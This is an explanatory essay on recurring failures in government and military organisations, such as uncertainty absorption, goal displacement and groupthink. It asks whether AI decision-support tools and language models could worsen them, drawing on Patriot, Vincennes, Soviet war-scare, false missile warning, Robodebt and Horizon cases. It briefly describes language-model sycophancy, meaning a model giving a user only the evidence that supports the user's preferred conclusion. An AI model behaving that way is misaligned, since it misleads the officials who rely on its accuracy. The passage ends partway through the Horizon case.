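# Organisational failures in government and military decision making, and how AI could make them worse

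## What is an organisational pathology, and how could AI make one worse?

An organisational pathology is a recurring failure that comes from an organisation's structure and routines, and would probably happen again with different people in the same posts. Sociologists, psychologists and political theorists have described such failures since at least the 1940s, in welfare offices, cabinets and space agencies. Many of these failures arise in gathering information, drafting papers and recommending actions, and governments and armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for all three. Whether AI makes the failures worse is mostly an empirical question, though it also depends on what "worse" means.

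### A doubtful finding on its way to the minister

In a hypothetical case, an analyst in a defence ministry counts more fuel lorries in satellite photographs of a neighbouring country's naval base than she did last month. She writes that the fleet might be getting ready to sail, but that a routine delivery would look the same and cloud covered a third of the quay. Her section head, who has forty such notes to read, cuts this to two sentences and keeps only the first possibility. The directorate puts them in a weekly report under the heading "probable preparations". An interdepartmental committee has a second report that seems to agree, though it drew on the same photographs, and writes that the fleet is preparing to sail. The minister's private office puts that at the top of a one-page brief, and the minister reads it as fact, although nobody involved has lied.

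The main failure here is uncertainty absorption, a term from March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958), a founding text of organisation theory. It happens when people pass on the conclusion they drew from some evidence, but not the evidence or the doubts about it. Readers higher up then have little means of checking the conclusion. The minister can trust or distrust the private office, but cannot see the cloud. The failure is hard to cure because the ministry could not work without passing on conclusions in this way, as no minister could read forty notes a day from every section.

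Rules can go wrong in much the same way. The sociologist Robert Merton described how in a 1940 essay, reprinted with slight changes in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). A bureaucracy needs reliable behaviour, so it instils devotion to its rules. Officials come to treat the rules as absolute, lose sight of their purposes, and cannot adapt to cases that the drafters did not foresee. Merton called this the displacement of goals, and later writers mostly call it goal displacement. It happens when a rule or measure meant to serve a purpose becomes the purpose. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship papers because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, even though its ship flew the American flag. In the invented ministry, the rule is the one-page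 limit, which exists so that the minister will read the brief. Once the private office cares mainly about fitting the page, the caveat is the easiest thing to cut. Merton added that officials seldom notice this happening, because they have come to value the rules for their own sake.

The committee could have caught the mistake. Suppose its chair has already told the minister's office to expect a warning, and the member from the foreign ministry, who has doubts, sees everyone nodding and says nothing. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis called this groupthink, in which a cohesive group's desire to agree overrides its judgement of the alternatives. Psychologists still dispute parts of his model. Groupthink also does not explain everything the committee did, since even a committee whose members argued freely would have been misled by two reports based on the same photographs.

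That double counting developed gradually. The ministry once required two independent sources for every warning. During a busy spring, staff let through a few warnings that fell short of this, nothing bad happened, and by autumn they accepted any two documents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers and managers had accepted damage to the booster rockets' seals on flight after flight because the shuttle had always come back. Each time nothing goes wrong, people take it as evidence that the old standard was too strict, and the looser practice becomes the new standard.

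Perhaps, too, each office assumed that another had looked at the photographs. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané showed in experiments that people respond more slowly to an emergency when they believe others are present. In this diffusion of responsibility, each person does less because someone else seems to be dealing with the problem. The same can happen when a machine seems to be dealing with it.

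If the minister acts on the brief and the fleet turns out never to have moved, parliament will want to know whose fault it was. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described the difficulty as the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) argues that the two obvious remedies both go wrong. Blaming individuals means either punishing people who could not have prevented the outcome or letting them "take responsibility" without facing any consequences. Blaming only the organisation treats every member as equally guilty or equally innocent. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately named no culprits in its report, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have torn the commission apart. Thompson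 still sees a place for individual blame. For instance, he rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because it would clear everyone involved.

All of these failures can happen without computers. They grow out of things that organisations do for good reasons, as Merton observed of rules. Summaries save time, rules make officials predictable, and committees bring in people who know different things. Much AI software is meant to provide more of these benefits, which is the simplest reason to suspect that it could also bring more of the same side effects.

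### What the software does in an office or headquarters

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or recommends an action, while a person formally decides. Such systems existed before modern AI, and some are simple programs that score or sort. Newer ones use machine learning to find statistical patterns in past data and apply them to new data. For example, a system could count the lorries in each day's photographs of every naval base and flag any base with an unusual number.

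Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University, and Steven Miller, who directs Harvard's International Security Program, have led a long project on how such systems might affect decisions about war. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes decision support from automated self-defence, in which a machine would itself calculate and carry out a response that amounts to starting a war. With decision support, a person makes the final decision and must approve the machine's output before it takes effect. Officials often call this having a human in the loop. Erskine and Miller doubt that this is very reassuring if the person can neither understand nor check the output.

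A large language model is an AI system that learns from a large amount of text and can answer questions and draft documents. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The model writes piece by piece, each time predicting what is likely to come next. Erskine and Miller infer from this that such models "always make things up", and that the result sometimes happens to match reality. This is a fair warning about the mechanism but a poor guide to how often the text is right, which varies with the model and the task and has to be measured. A very accurate model may even be harder for an organisation to manage. If ninety-nine summaries out of a hundred are faithful, few people will keep checking, and the unfaithful one will be hard to notice because it reads as smoothly as the rest.

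Office workers use language models to summarise, translate, search files and write first drafts, and armed forces have adopted them quickly. Erskine and Miller report that American defence and intelligence agencies gained access to Anthropic's Claude models in November 2024 through the data firm Palantir, which promised better intelligence analysis and help for officials making decisions. Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama model for planning military operations and studying adversaries' weaknesses. Just before their article went to press, the US Department of War announced a platform called GenAI.mil, which includes a version of Google's Gemini.

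How these tools affect a decision also depends on how people treat them. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing whatever the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Language models also tend towards sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. A section head who asks for "the evidence that the fleet is about to sail" may well get only the evidence that supports that conclusion.

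Suppose each of the ministry's four offices now uses a language model. The section head asks it for two sentences, the directorate for a merged weekly report, the committee for a draft assessment and the private office for one page. Each request is reasonable, but at each step the mention of cloud over the quay can drop out, now in seconds and in confident prose. The same model could also help. If the private office can use it to search the analyst's original note, it can find out at once what the warning is based on. Nobody asked before, because finding out took three telephone calls. Which outcome occurs depends a good deal on what the ministry asks the model to do and which files it lets the model read.

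### Four senses of "worse"

The claim that AI makes a pathology worse can mean that the failure happens more often, spreads further, happens faster or is harder for people to detect. In practice, one of these can occur without the others, and each needs different evidence.

The ministry could test whether using a language model causes caveats to be lost more often by randomly assigning half of its reports to staff with a model and half to staff without one, then comparing the share of final briefs in each group that omit a caveat from the source. Comparing the years before and after a purchase would give much weaker evidence, because workload, staff and politics also change over that time.

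A failure can spread further without becoming more likely in any one office. A careless section head drops caveats in only one section, but if a model shared by the whole government tends to drop a certain kind of caveat, it will do so everywhere at once, and the reports will then seem to confirm one another. Evidence of this would be offices with the same tool making errors on the same cases more often than offices with different tools do. Erskine and Miller also worry about the reverse. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them protective of their independence, and if each builds its own systems, a president could face competing machine assessments during a crisis. That would be confusing, but the president could see that the assessments disagreed.

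Speed matters only relative to the time an organisation needs to correct itself. Suppose the brief takes four days to reach the minister and a satellite passes over the base every two. If the sky is clear, the next photographs arrive in time to show that the brief is wrong. If software gets the brief to the minister in an hour, the minister reads it before the photographs arrive, even though nobody has made a new mistake. A study of speed therefore needs to measure both the time from the original error to an action that is hard to undo and the time from the error to its discovery. If AI shortens the checking by as much as the drafting, things may be no worse.

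Detection is the hardest of these to study, because researchers cannot count errors that nobody found. They usually get around this by planting errors and measuring how many of them reviewers catch and how long it takes.

Detection also distorts the other measurements. In a made-up example, an office writes 1,000 assessments a year, and 2% of them, or 20, lose an important caveat. Reviewers catch and record 10 of these failures and miss the other 10. With AI, the office writes 5,000 assessments and the failure rate falls to 1%, which makes 50 failures. The reviewers now have five times as much to read, in better prose, and catch only one failure in ten, so they record 5 and miss 45. Both the recorded failures and the true failure rate have halved, but more than four times as many bad assessments go up to ministers undetected. The distortion can also run the other way. Software that logs every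 step may reveal failures that had always been there, and AI then gets the blame for them.

### Does AI change the organisation, or does the organisation decide what AI does?

Erskine and Miller organise their work around four "complications" they expect AI to bring to decisions on the use of force, which they first surveyed in *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024). One is the displacement of human judgement. States try to deter each other on the assumption that a human on the other side feels fear, holds back and can read a signal, and a machine may do none of this. Erskine and Miller cite a scenario by the lawyer Ashley Deeks in which an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot interpret a warning shot. Another is automation bias, along with the loss of skill that follows when people stop exercising their own judgement. A third is opacity. A government that went to war partly on the output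 of a system it cannot explain may be unable to justify the war to its citizens or to other states.

The fourth complication is AI's effect on organisations, including their pathologies. Automation bias concerns one person using one machine, but here Erskine and Miller ask what happens to a whole institution, including its structure, chain of command and habits of deciding, once AI systems are used throughout it. They call the subject relatively neglected, and their own descriptions of it have changed. Erskine's 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, refers to the likelihood that AI would exacerbate "organisational decision-making pathologies". Erskine's August 2025 version for Australia's Department of Defence refers instead to effects on structures and chains of command, "whether degrading or enhancing" decisions. The 2026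 article keeps both possibilities and mentions pathologies as something AI might "even" exacerbate. The change may only be a matter of drafting, but it fits the argument, which gives good reasons to expect AI to affect organisations and less reason to be sure whether it will make their decisions better or worse. Erskine and Miller say that their broader proposal, that AI will increasingly enter decisions to go to war, remains speculative.

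In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay, who studies military information systems at the Georgia Institute of Technology, treats AI as a way of making prediction easier, in the broad sense of using available information to fill in what is missing. A decision also needs data and judgement, by which Lindsay means knowing which outcomes one prefers. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much one minds getting wet. As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, and both depend on institutions, such as common standards, well-kept records and accepted ways of settling arguments about aims.

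This leads Lindsay to his main claim, that the degree to which a task is institutionalised explains how well it will automate. He argues that war meets hardly any of the eight conditions for successful machine learning drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, which include well-defined inputs and outputs, clear feedback and a world that does not change too quickly. Tolerance for error is a partial exception, because commanders accept a fair amount of error, though not in nuclear operations or hostage rescues. The promising uses are those that resemble civilian office work, such as logistics, personnel, administration and intelligence analysis.

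On this view, a ministry's results with AI depend heavily on the ministry itself. But Lindsay's article also gives reasons to think AI does more than reveal how good an organisation already was. He expects it to add complexity, with more systems to maintain, more haggling over data between agencies that keep secrets from each other, and more openings for an enemy to tamper with the systems' inputs. Armed forces that rely on AI would then depend on skilled people more than before.

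Lindsay was writing about the systems of 2023, and part of the argument is now out of date. One of the eight conditions was that the task should not involve long chains of reasoning that draw on varied background knowledge, but the models of 2026 can handle many such chains. The point about judgement has held up better, because a more capable model does not resolve disagreements within a government about what it wants.

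A bigger difficulty is that Lindsay expects automation to go most smoothly in offices with standard forms and settled procedures, which is where Merton found goal displacement. If a model got every brief onto one page, on time and under the right headings, it would count as a success by most measures an office keeps, even if every brief were missing its caveat. So automation can work well in Lindsay's sense while making a pathology worse.

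The two accounts lead to different expectations, so in principle they can be tested. If AI itself changes how organisations fail, then even a well-run ministry should fail differently after adopting it. If institutions matter more, the same software should work well in one ministry and badly in another, and the differences between ministries should be larger than the changes within each one after adoption. The accounts could both be partly right. A ministry that already sends senior officials the analyst's note along with the brief probably risks little by letting a model write the summary. One that discards the note cannot find out what the summary left out, and with a model it can produce many more summaries.

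## What happened when earlier machines entered military command?

Armed forces put computers between their sensors and their commanders long before language models existed, and investigators have reconstructed some of the resulting failures almost minute by minute. The four cases below date from 1979 to 2003. The machines involved followed rules that engineers had written rather than learning from data, but the crews, headquarters and intelligence services around them were much like the organisations that now use AI.

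### Patriot batteries and allied aircraft, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main weapon against missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its computer sorts them into types, and in automatic mode a battery fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing a total of three airmen.

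In the first incident, the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was heading for them. They had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), and they fired. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the human causes of the shootdowns.

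A reliable identification system might have saved both aircraft. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which answers a coded radio challenge. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that Mode IV, the encrypted military form of IFF, had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The panel could not understand why nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. One reason is probably that people had come to accept the failures because they killed nobody in exercises, a pattern known as the normalisation of deviance.

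Hawley found that a series of operational tests had already revealed Patriot's classification errors. Developers looked for better software and assumed that operators would catch the errors in the meantime, but nobody tested whether they could. Neither the training courses nor the crews' written procedures mentioned the errors, so crews went to war believing that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. Uncertainty absorption occurred here as information passed down from testers to crews.

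The crews were also poorly prepared to question the system. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which conceded that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had weakened. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills". Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had encouraged complacency, and Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) reports that the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned against this reliance on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, without effect. He has a stake in this account because the shootdowns proved him right, but the Defense Science Board, which had no such stake, also concluded that the Army had taught operators to trust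 the software in conditions that did not suit it.

The Patriot's design fitted the Iraq war badly. Automatic fire makes sense against a mass of incoming missiles, but by the board's figures about 60 Patriot units faced only nine enemy missiles in thirty days, while allied aircraft made some 41,000 flights. As a rough illustration, if every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and a computer that misread one in a million would still have produced two or three false targets. A test with a few hundred flights would almost certainly miss an error that rare.

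After the loss of the Tornado, commanders improvised a safeguard by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But a battery was still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no missile at the end of the track, and the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure.

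The board of inquiry recommended reprimanding that officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army taught them to do, and developers, trainers and commanders had been making the underlying mistakes for years. The case is a clear example of Thompson's problem of many hands.

The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But crews testing new Patriot software in 2006 made errors much like those of 2003, and in 2017 Hawley reported that such errors still happened, especially when a test departed from its script.

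### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Both airliners and fighter jets used the Bandar Abbas airport. About seven minutes after first detecting the aircraft, the Vincennes hit it with two missiles. All 290 people on board died.

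The USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and weapons. According to the official inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Aegis displayed the aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude. It also displayed the aircraft's reply to the identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which was code 6760 in Mode III, a mode that both civilian and military aircraft can use. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The crew supplied the identity, first "unknown-assumed enemy" and then "F-14", a fighter that Iran flew. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to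 identify types of aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, use the case to show the harm that algorithm aversion can do. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output, but the inquiry does not support that account.

The crew had mostly correct figures that fitted an airliner, since the aircraft was climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and answering in Mode III. The machine had not identified it as an airliner, so the crew did not overrule the machine.

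The false identity came from a real signal that the airliner never sent. About three minutes into the flight, the identification supervisor saw a different reply, Mode II code 1100, on a separate IFF display. American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the zone that the display was interrogating stayed on the airport instead of following the aircraft. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. The equipment did mislead its user on this point, and Fogarty recommended looking for a way to make the zone follow the selected track.

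The supervisor announced a "possible F-14". Within about a minute, another operator had tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, and the ship's senior air-defence adviser had reported an inbound Iranian F-14 to the admiral commanding in the Gulf. Both had dropped the word "possible", as the imaginary ministry dropped mention of the cloud over the quay, but in seconds instead of days.

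As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was losing height and gaining speed, although his own console showed it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists attributed this to stress and to what they called "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort what they perceive to match what they expect. The air-defence adviser passed the report to Rogers without checking the console in front of him, which showed the correct altitude. He later testified that he had been reacting to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching the gunboats on the large screens, which could not show altitude as it changed.

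Fogarty's team never fully explained the false reports of descent. They suggested that the petty officer might have called out the range and listeners might have mistaken it for altitude. Another possibility is that someone confused two tracks. The ship first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then as 4131. About two minutes before the ship fired its missiles, an operator who had used the old number called it up again for five seconds, when it belonged to a different aircraft 110 miles away. The team ruled out two aircraft sharing a number on the data link during the engagement, but that does not quite rule out someone reading the wrong aircraft's data.

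There were chances to catch the mistake. One officer saw the aircraft slowly rising, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, but the engagement went on. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and given that officer's usual post to someone less experienced. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought this had removed a double check. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members thought the aircraft was carrying pilgrims. They said they had told the ship's tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it. According to a U.S. Naval Institute case study, the frigate's captain thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

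The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer data alone, and Crist thought the last report of descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted this. He argued that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile anyway, because it was unidentified, had come from a partly military airfield, and was flying straight at a ship in combat and ignoring its warnings. His argument is reasonable for the F-14 label but weaker for altitude, which the investigation itself called one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile.

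The error also travelled up the chain of command. The Vincennes reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. The headquarters in the Gulf had no live data link to check this, and forwarded it. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe then told the public the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor. Both claims were false, and the ship's tapes had recorded the correct altitude.

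### The Soviet search for signs of attack

On the Vincennes, expectation distorted what a few frightened people saw. The Soviet RYaN programme raises the possibility that an intelligence service could similarly distort what its officers see over several years by telling them what to find.

At a secret meeting in May 1981, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and KGB head Yuri Andropov set out their fears about the new Reagan administration, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018). Andropov believed the administration was preparing for nuclear war. Soviet intelligence began a worldwide search for signs of a surprise attack, in a programme named after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

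Moscow sent officers abroad lists of signs to look for, such as lights burning late in government buildings and unusual drives for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that many officers did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and an officer who found nothing might seem lazy or naive. Moscow read the reports as grounds for alarm and asked for more. Filling in the lists had become the job, a case of goal displacement similar to the American body counts in Vietnam.

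Moscow also had a computer model. *The Soviet “War Scare”* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in 2015, describes how the model used more than 40,000 weighted elements to score Soviet strength against a fixed American value of 100. Soviet officials considered 60 the minimum for safety, and by 1984 the score was down to 45. The board called the Soviets "highly dependent" on the model during the war scare, in a passage quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. A single score hides doubts about its inputs, so if a report that an officer in London did not believe went into the database, nobody reading the score could have known.

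The scare supposedly peaked in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The American review concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that spent twelve years getting the review released, takes this as proof that the danger was real. It has also shown that parts of the exercise matched the Soviet list of signs. For example, NATO tested new procedures for releasing weapons, and some participants mistakenly called bomber flights nuclear "strikes".

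Other historians doubt that RYaN mattered much. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that the programme was "nowhere near operational" at the time of the exercise, and that Warsaw Pact observers watched Able Archer fairly calmly. The CIA had also played down the danger in 1984. If Miles is right, Soviet leaders probably did not depend heavily on the model, at least in 1983. RYaN is therefore poor evidence that a computer almost started a war. The account of the reporting incentives is more credible because it does not require the model to have worked, though much of it relies on Gordievsky's testimony.

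### False warnings of missile attack, 1979 to 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and the bomber command in Nebraska showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Somebody had let data from a training scenario into the live warning system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected a launch. They decided within about six minutes that the warning was false, but some fighters had already taken off.

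The next false warnings came on 3 and 6 June 1980. Screens at the bomber command showed incoming missiles in numbers that changed without any pattern, while screens at the headquarters in Colorado showed none. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers again checked the sensors, found no missiles and stood the crews down. A faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar had caused the warnings. The communication line constantly carried test messages with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip was changing some of the zeros to twos.

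Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate's armed services committee and concluded in October 1980 that the human part of the system had worked even though the electronics had not. This seems right, but the humans were helped by a second source of information that did not pass through the faulty equipment, and by a procedure requiring them to consult it. To fix the faults, the air-defence command then moved its testing to a separate site and added checks for corrupted messages.

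The most famous false warning came on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that Petrov is the sort of person people imagine when they ask for a human in the loop, and writes that he decided not to alert his superiors. Petrov said in interviews that he did telephone them, and told them the alarm was false.

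Petrov said he doubted the alarm because a real first strike would hardly begin with five missiles, he did not trust such a new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said that he had been far from certain. Much of his doubt came from his background as an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses. He later said that colleagues with a purely military education might have passed the alarm on as genuine. His superiors gave him no reward for his judgement and reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date during the alarm.

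The Soviet military still deserves some credit, because it had assigned an officer to assess satellite alarms before they reached the leadership, and it had radars that could confirm or contradict them. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the satellite alarm alone would have led to a launch even if Petrov had passed it on. But the military had no assurance that the next duty officer would be equally sceptical. The story also relies largely on what Petrov remembered years later.

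### Trust, repair and the cases that nobody investigated

Relying too much on the Patriot system killed three airmen in Iraq, while neglect of the data from Aegis on the Vincennes contributed to the deaths of 290 people over the Gulf. The Vincennes was not an example of algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because Aegis gave no advice on the aircraft's identity that the officers could reject. They believed what they heard from each other over the figures on their own consoles. Although a Patriot crew needed to be more suspicious of its screen, the Vincennes's air-defence adviser needed only to look at his, so the case counts against any simple rule that people should trust machines less.

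The false alarms differed from the disasters in that someone had the job of checking. Time alone does not explain the difference. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only seconds, but the Vincennes tracked Flight 655 for about as long as the Americans took to dismiss the warning of 1979. The warning centres' procedures required officers to check the sensors, whereas nobody on the Vincennes had the specific task of comparing what people were shouting with what the computer showed. Crowe later recommended that the senior air-defence officers confirm important reports of that kind. A Patriot battery often had nobody to ask, because its links to other radars and headquarters were so poor that the Defense Science Board described it as potentially "very much alone".

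Training, repairs and incentives for reporting mattered in most of the cases. The Army drilled Patriot crews in routines and left a known fault in the identification friend or foe (IFF) system in place, while the American warning centres fixed their faults after two scares. RYaN rewarded officers for raising alarm, whereas people in the Patriot programme had an incentive to play down problems. When the Army's developers sought approval to release new software after the 2006 test, Hawley found that their request mostly ignored the human errors the test had exposed and gave the usual assurance that all was well. Laboratory experiments on over-reliance usually test one person with one machine, so they would miss most of these organisational factors.

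The known cases are also a skewed sample, because governments set up inquiries after disasters and frightening near misses, and seldom after a machine and its operators have performed well. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 lesser, little-known alarms in the American warning system in the eighteen months to June 1980, and officers routinely dismissed nearly all of them.

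Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends heavily on the denominator. Two of the eleven Patriot engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. Across all 41,000 allied flights, Patriot shot down about one in 20,000. The rate per engagement is the better guide to whether a commander should believe a target is hostile when the system is about to fire, while the rate per flight better describes the risk to a pilot. We can't tell from either rate how crews would have done with less automation. Even Hawley, who has criticised Patriot for decades, thinks intercepting ballistic missiles is too fast and complicated for people to do without a great deal of automation.

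## What happened when governments automated decisions about citizens?

Most of the military failures unfolded in minutes. Governments have also used computers to accuse citizens of owing or stealing money, and some of those failures lasted years. Three of the best-documented cases, in Australia, Britain and the American state of Michigan, involved ordinary software that averaged incomes, kept accounts or applied fixed rules, rather than today's AI. Two later cases, from 2025, involved language models. In any of these cases, the software may have caused the harm, worsened harm that officials were already doing, or given officials a reason not to investigate.

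### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to 2010. It began as a pilot in 2015 and grew quickly the next year. The department's software compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported every fortnight with the yearly total the tax office held from each employer. If the two did not match and the person did not send in payslips or other evidence, the software spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights, which officials called income averaging, and calculated a debt from the result.

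Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight to someone with no earnings, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An invented claimant, Mia, earns A$2,000 a fortnight at a cannery for the first half of the year and claims nothing. Then the cannery closes. She claims for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no earnings, and receives A$500 each time. Tax records show that she earned A$26,000 that year, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. At that income she would be entitled to only A$50 a fortnight (500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100)). The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, and she gets a demand for A$5,850. She owes nothing, but to prove it she needs payslips, perhaps five years old, from a company that no longer exists.

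Averaging gives the right answer for anyone who earned the same amount all year, but people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year usually have not. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

Staff had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before 2015, but they investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. With the new software, the department could start that many cases in a week. It could do this only because it had stopped looking for missing payslips itself and left that to claimants. Automation therefore expanded an existing bad practice by removing the work that had limited it.

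In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. The Department of Human Services was developing the proposal on its own, and the royal commission found no evidence that it received the advice at the time. An early 2015 briefing for a minister mentioned that the law might have to change, but the proposal that went to cabinet said no change was necessary and did not explain that the scheme relied on averaging.

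In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming out. Uncertainty absorption can explain how a doubt drops out on the way to ministers without anyone intending it, but some of these officials seem to have wanted that to happen.

They had several more chances to act on it. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office investigated in 2017, its report did not address whether averaging was legal. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the royal commission's finding that this omission gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". In September 2017, the Department of Social Services' lawyers sought advice that would justify averaging, according to Neilson's *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt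 report* (2023). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of an administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging. The tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings and the government did not appeal, so the department could treat each ruling as settling only that case. In 2018 an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version.

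In November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry by the financial regulator APRA, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on income averaging alone. A test case was then before the Federal Court. By that time the government had wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Under a 2021 court settlement, the government cancelled the debts, refunded what people had paid and added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after lawyers for the victims argued that the royal commission had uncovered evidence of deliberate wrongdoing.

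Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26, and anyone who could do that calculation could see what was wrong with the method. Officials had a reason not to look, mainly that the savings they had promised ministers depended on the debts being real. Making the algorithm more transparent, as people often ask, would therefore have done little.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

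Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu built for the UK Post Office, which introduced it in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. Faults in Horizon sometimes created false shortfalls, and the Post Office took many of these as signs of theft or false accounting. It could bring private prosecutions, so it investigated and prosecuted cases in which it was also the supposed victim.

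About 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The Post Office brought more than 700 of these cases, and other prosecutors brought the rest. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, and that at least 59 others had considered suicide.

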